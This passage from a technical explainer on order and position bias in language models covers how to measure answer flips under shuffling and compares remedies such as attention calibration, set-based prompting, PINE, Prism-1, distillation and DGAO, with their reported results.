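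2. Send each question five times in the usual order and five times in random orders, keeping the same label on each document as it moves.
3. Compare the content of the answers, and count the questions on which any of the five differs, separately for the repeats and the shuffles.
4. Read the questions that changed only when shuffled, and look for a common cause such as copies, conflicting sources or a missing date.

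This takes 2,000 calls. If answers change on 6% of questions across the repeats and on 18% across the shuffles, order accounts for roughly 12 points. With 200 questions, the 18% is accurate to about plus or minus 5 points. For multiple-choice questions, a team can try all 24 arrangements of four options, as *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) did in its evaluation.

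The repeats are necessary because a team can't always turn randomness off. GPT-6.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting, and Google Cloud strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at the default of 1.0. If answers vary a lot even in the usual order, the team should repeat the shuffled orders as well.

In production, the system can run each important request with the passages in several random orders and send it to a person if the answers disagree. More orders catch more unstable cases. If a fifth of all orders would change an answer, the answers will differ 32% of the time with two runs, 48% with three and 67% with five. The person should see both answers and the evidence for each. Different reviewers should get the passages in different orders, since order can affect people's judgments too.

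A person should also review some stable answers, because a model can be wrong in every order. A random sample would show how common such errors are, and a conflict-aware abstention score might help find the riskiest answers. If the pipeline retrieves past decisions, the team should have a separate model redo a sample of them, since a wrong record can cause errors in every order.

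## Can a model be made indifferent to order?

Developers can change how a model computes so that the order of chosen items has no effect on its output, but this can lower accuracy or slow the model down. Training usually reduces order effects without removing them. Both approaches require access to the model's parameters, so builders who rent a commercial model can't use either one, and nearly all published results come from open models.

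### Subtracting the attention due to position

An early remedy corrected the attention weights directly. *Found in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (not the 2023 ranking method of the same name), treats the attention a passage receives as the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. To estimate the bonus, the researchers put the same dummy document in each position in turn. The document's relevance never changes, so any difference in attention must come from position.

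Suppose the first passage receives 0.09 attention and a middle one 0.05, while the dummy receives 0.07 and 0.01 in the same positions. Subtracting the dummy's values leaves 0.02 for the first passage and 0.04 for the middle one, so the middle one is probably more relevant. The method then redistributes attention among the passages according to the corrected values.

When the gold passage was in the middle of 20, ordinary attention ranked it among the top three for 21% of questions, and corrected attention did so for 68%. The model had often picked up which passage was relevant, but position masked the signal. These are the accuracies (%) on the Wikipedia questions from the original lost-in-the-middle test, for two models with 7 billion parameters:

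| Model | 1st | 10th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna, corrected | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 58.1 |
| Tulu | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu, corrected | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 53.9 |

Across two datasets and two list lengths, the correction raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points when the relevant passage was in the middle. But it lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 5.5 points when that passage came first, and both models still depended heavily on position. A simpler method, which sorts the passages by the attention they receive, had higher average accuracy in five of the eight comparisons. The correction also needs an extra run of the model for each position.

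### Giving every passage the same starting position

A transformer gets order from the causal mask and the position numbers, so an exact fix has to change both. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called set-based prompting. The table shows a prompt with a one-token instruction, a two-token passage A, a three-token passage B, and a one-token question.

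| Token | Usual position | Usually draws on | New position | Now draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | itself | 1 | itself |
| A, first | 2 | instruction | 2 | instruction |
| A, second | 3 | instruction, A | 3 | instruction, A |
| B, first | 4 | instruction, A | 2 | instruction |
| B, second | 5 | instruction, A, B | 3 | instruction, B |
| B, third | 6 | instruction, A, B | 4 | instruction, B |
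| Question | 7 | everything | 5 | everything |

Both passages now start at position 2, and neither can attend to the other. The question still attends to both, but attention by itself ignores order, so swapping A and B can't change the output. The words inside each passage keep their order. The guarantee fails if the system numbers the passages by their place in the list, because swapping the passages then changes their numbers.

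The method needs no training and slightly less computation than usual. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, since the model wasn't trained on tokens that share a position, and it can't use one passage to interpret another until it reaches the question. On MMLU, McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the method with all 24 orders of the answer options. Llama 2 models did about as well as they did in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 models did as badly as in their worst order. With ten documents, dividing them into a few parallel groups worked better than making all ten parallel, but this keeps some of the order.

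The loss in performance seems larger in newer models. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested set-based prompting on five sets of multiple-choice decisions, where Gemma 4 12B scored 48.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 50.9%. The same models reached 80.4% and 77.9% with an ordinary prompt after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Part of that difference comes from the fine-tuning.

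Fine-tuning on the new format can recover the lost accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in that format and tested it on a different set, CommonsenseQA. The fine-tuned model answered more questions correctly than the original model got right in at least one of two orders. The training had to push the correct answer's score above that of the best wrong answer by a set margin. The usual training objective, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, made accuracy worse.

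### Letting the passages draw on each other

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called PINE that keeps the connections between passages, so every passage can draw on every other one. To make this resemble the input the model was trained on, PINE gives each passage the last position while the model is processing it. The other passages go in front of it, with the most important ones closest. PINE measures importance by attention computed without position numbers, so the original order has no effect. It ranks the passages the same way for the question's tokens.

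The proof works layer by layer. If the hidden states entering a layer don't depend on the order of the passages, neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the hidden states that come out. The first layer starts from the tokens, which don't depend on the order, so the final output can't either.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers. They report gains on the reasoning questions of about 8 to 10 points over a random order in most cases. This table shows accuracy (%) for four of the models. The averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

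| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

A random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for both Llama models it scored below both, so something else must have differed between those runs. Compared with that average, PINE barely improved Llama 3 8B's score and improved the other models' scores by 3.5 to 6.4 points. PINE raised Llama 3 70B's score by 1.2 points with 10 retrieved documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20.

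PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing when comparing two answers and about eight times as long with 20 documents, although the code was not optimised. Averaging over eight orders would take roughly as long as PINE did with 20 documents, but it would not make the results completely independent of order.

The guarantee can also fail in practice. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out that PINE's importance scores are so close together that the number format most models use rounds some of them to the same value. The original order may then break the tie. Their alternative puts the passages in one fixed sequence, such as alphabetical order, and rotates it so that each passage comes last while the model processes it. This is faster than PINE, but the sequence is arbitrary. Teng and colleagues tested a simpler setup, in which they sorted the answer options and then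 used an ordinary prompt. Switching from A–Z to Z–A changed 7% to 9% of the answers.

### Scoring each option alone

A model that ignores order can still react to the mix of options. Teng and colleagues added one irrelevant option to each question and found that every standard method they tested, including the order-invariant ones, shifted some probability among the original options. The shift ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points.

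Their own design, Prism-1, prevents this by never letting the model compare options. After reading the question, the model processes each option separately and gives it the score

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where the probabilities are for whether that option is correct. The scores then become probabilities that add up to 1. Adding an option can't change another option's score, so it can't reverse the ranking of the others. After fine-tuning, Prism-1 scored 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, about the same as fine-tuned models with an ordinary prompt. Those models still changed about 7% of their answers after one shuffle.

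One comparison supports letting the model process each option left to right, as it usually does. Teng and colleagues built a version of *Set-LLM* (2025), another trained design with a proof of invariance, and it was 4.0 and 5.9 points less accurate than Prism-1.

Separate scoring doesn't suit every choice. It was less accurate than direct comparison at finding flawed research proposals, and an option such as "none of the above" has no meaning without the other options.

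### Inputs that need their order

"None of the above" is also a problem for designs that only hide the order, because the model has no information about which options come before that one. Yoon and colleagues therefore run both the ordinary model and the order-invariant one, add 0.2 to the ordinary model's probability, and keep the answer with the higher score. If the ordinary model gives its answer a probability of 0.60 and the other model gives a different answer 0.75, the system keeps the ordinary model's answer, because its adjusted score is 0.80. The ordinary model's answer can depend on order, so the combined system is not invariant.

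Order matters in email threads, patient notes, instructions with several steps and successive drafts of a document. Set-based prompting and PINE let a builder mark some parts of the prompt as interchangeable and keep the rest in order. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that attention calibration can also remove something useful, because extra weight on the beginning and end may suit some documents.

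### Teaching the weak positions from the strong one

Training can use a model's answers when the relevant passage is in its best position to improve its answers when the passage is elsewhere. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions with the passage containing the answer placed first. They then moved the passage and trained the model to give each word of that answer the same probability as before. Training gave more weight to positions where the match was poor. A penalty called anchoring kept performance from slipping when the passage came first.

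The table shows how each step affected Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy (%) with 20 documents. The gap is the difference between the best and worst positions.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| Copy the answers only | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Match the probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 5.9 |
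| Also stress weak positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| Also anchor first place | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

Copying the answers nearly closed the gap, but mostly by lowering performance in the best position. The full method raised the average by 7.2 points, though performance in the first position still fell by 3.7 points. The improvement carried over to longer lists. Mistral 7B, trained on lists of 20 documents, had a gap of 3.0 points on lists of 50, down from 17.8.

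In one study, researchers took questions that need two passages, put both passages at the end of the context, and recorded the model's reasoning. They then trained the model to reason the same way when the passages were elsewhere. Across 12 arrangements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 26.8% to 38.4% before training and from 46.5% to 51.3% afterward.

The method requires training questions with a known gold passage, which contested questions don't have. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also measured only average accuracy at each position, not the flip rate.

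### Consistent but wrong

Training a model to give consistent answers can make it less useful, because repeating a wrong answer, or "I don't know", satisfies the goal as well as repeating the right one. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Towards Order Fairness* with a method called Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

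For each question, the model answers with the context in eight random orders. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whether or not the answers agree. DGAO then calculates an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer:

advantage = α(question average − batch average) + (1 − α)(reward − question average)

The first part favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours the right answers within a question. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. Suppose a batch contains three questions, so that the batch average is 0.5:

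| Answers to the question | First part, before weighting | Second part, before weighting | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all eight orders | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Right in four orders | 0 | +0.5 if right, −0.5 if wrong | +0.25 if right, −0.25 if wrong |
| Same wrong answer in all eight | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The answers to the third question are perfectly consistent, but training discourages them, which guards against stable errors. GRPO, a common method that compares only answers to the same question, would provide no training signal on the first or third question because all eight answers to each have the same reward.

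However, at α = 0.5 the question average cancels out of the formula, leaving half the difference between the reward and the batch average. Every right answer gets the same encouragement, regardless of how the model did in the other orders. In its main setting, DGAO therefore has no separate reward for stability. It rewards correct answers in many orders, and a model that is always right is also consistent. (A final step rescales the advantages across the batch, which doesn't change this.)

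Chu and colleagues compared DGAO with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on eight shuffled copies of each example. They measured consistency as the share of the eight orders that gave the most common answer, and overconfidence as the share that gave the most common wrong answer. The table shows the results (%) for Llama 3.2 3B on SearchQA, with five documents per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Overconfidence |
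|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.7 | 81.2 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on shuffled copies | 56.3 | 86.5 | 33.5 |
| PINE | 52.2 | 75.3 | 26.1 |
| Gold document always first | 62.5 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| DGAO | 62.5 | 84.7 | 25.4 |

Training on shuffled copies raised consistency but lowered accuracy, producing the stable errors that the researchers were worried about. Repeating the same examples too often may have caused this. When Teng and colleagues used a fresh random order each time, more training raised accuracy by about a point, although one shuffle still changed about 6% of the answers. PINE's result is hard to interpret because a working order-invariant design should be 100% consistent.

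DGAO helped most on SearchQA. On SQuAD v2, another reading test, the same model's accuracy rose by 1.7 points and its consistency by 0.6. On maths problems, where the method shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by no more than about a point in any model. Raising α to 0.7 does reward stability separately, and on SearchQA it increased consistency to 86.8% but lowered accuracy to 61.2%. Training with DGAO took about four times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model runs at normal speed.

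### Training, size or thinking mode

A larger model doesn't always replace this kind of training. On SearchQA, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was about as consistent after DGAO (87.8%) as the 14-billion version after ordinary fine-tuning (87.5%), and the smaller model was 4 points more accurate. On a maths test, though, the larger model was right 58% of the time and the smaller one 43%. Training in many orders mainly helped the model use the documents, whereas increasing its size improved its abilities.

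In the distillation study, increasing model size from 14 to 32 billion parameters reduced the position gap with 30 documents by only 1.1 points, from 8.1 to 7.0. Training reduced it to 3.4 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. Results on a second dataset are less reliable because the two untrained models have identical scores at six of the seven positions, probably because of a copying error.

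Thinking mode made accuracy more even across positions in earlier tests, and *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training on another model's long reasoning. With 50 documents, models trained this way kept steady accuracy wherever the gold document was, while ordinary long-context models did better when it was near the beginning or end of the context. Thinking is the only one of these remedies that a user of a commercial model can switch on, but it adds time and cost to every request and doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order.

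Most of these methods have been tried only on small models. Attention calibration used 7-billion-parameter models, Prism-1 used models of 8 and 12 billion, and DGAO used models of 3 to 14 billion. Distillation went up to 32 billion and PINE to 110 billion, but none of the studies changed a current frontier model. Some frontier models already have very small order effects when they reason at length, so they may have less to gain.

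Systems that must answer immediately have more to gain from being made indifferent to order. Teng and colleagues tested two commercial decision models that return probabilities without reasoning. Shuffling the order once changed 4.7% of Jev 1.13's answers and 7.6% of Mercury Decide's, while repeating the identical question changed 1.3% and 0.7%.
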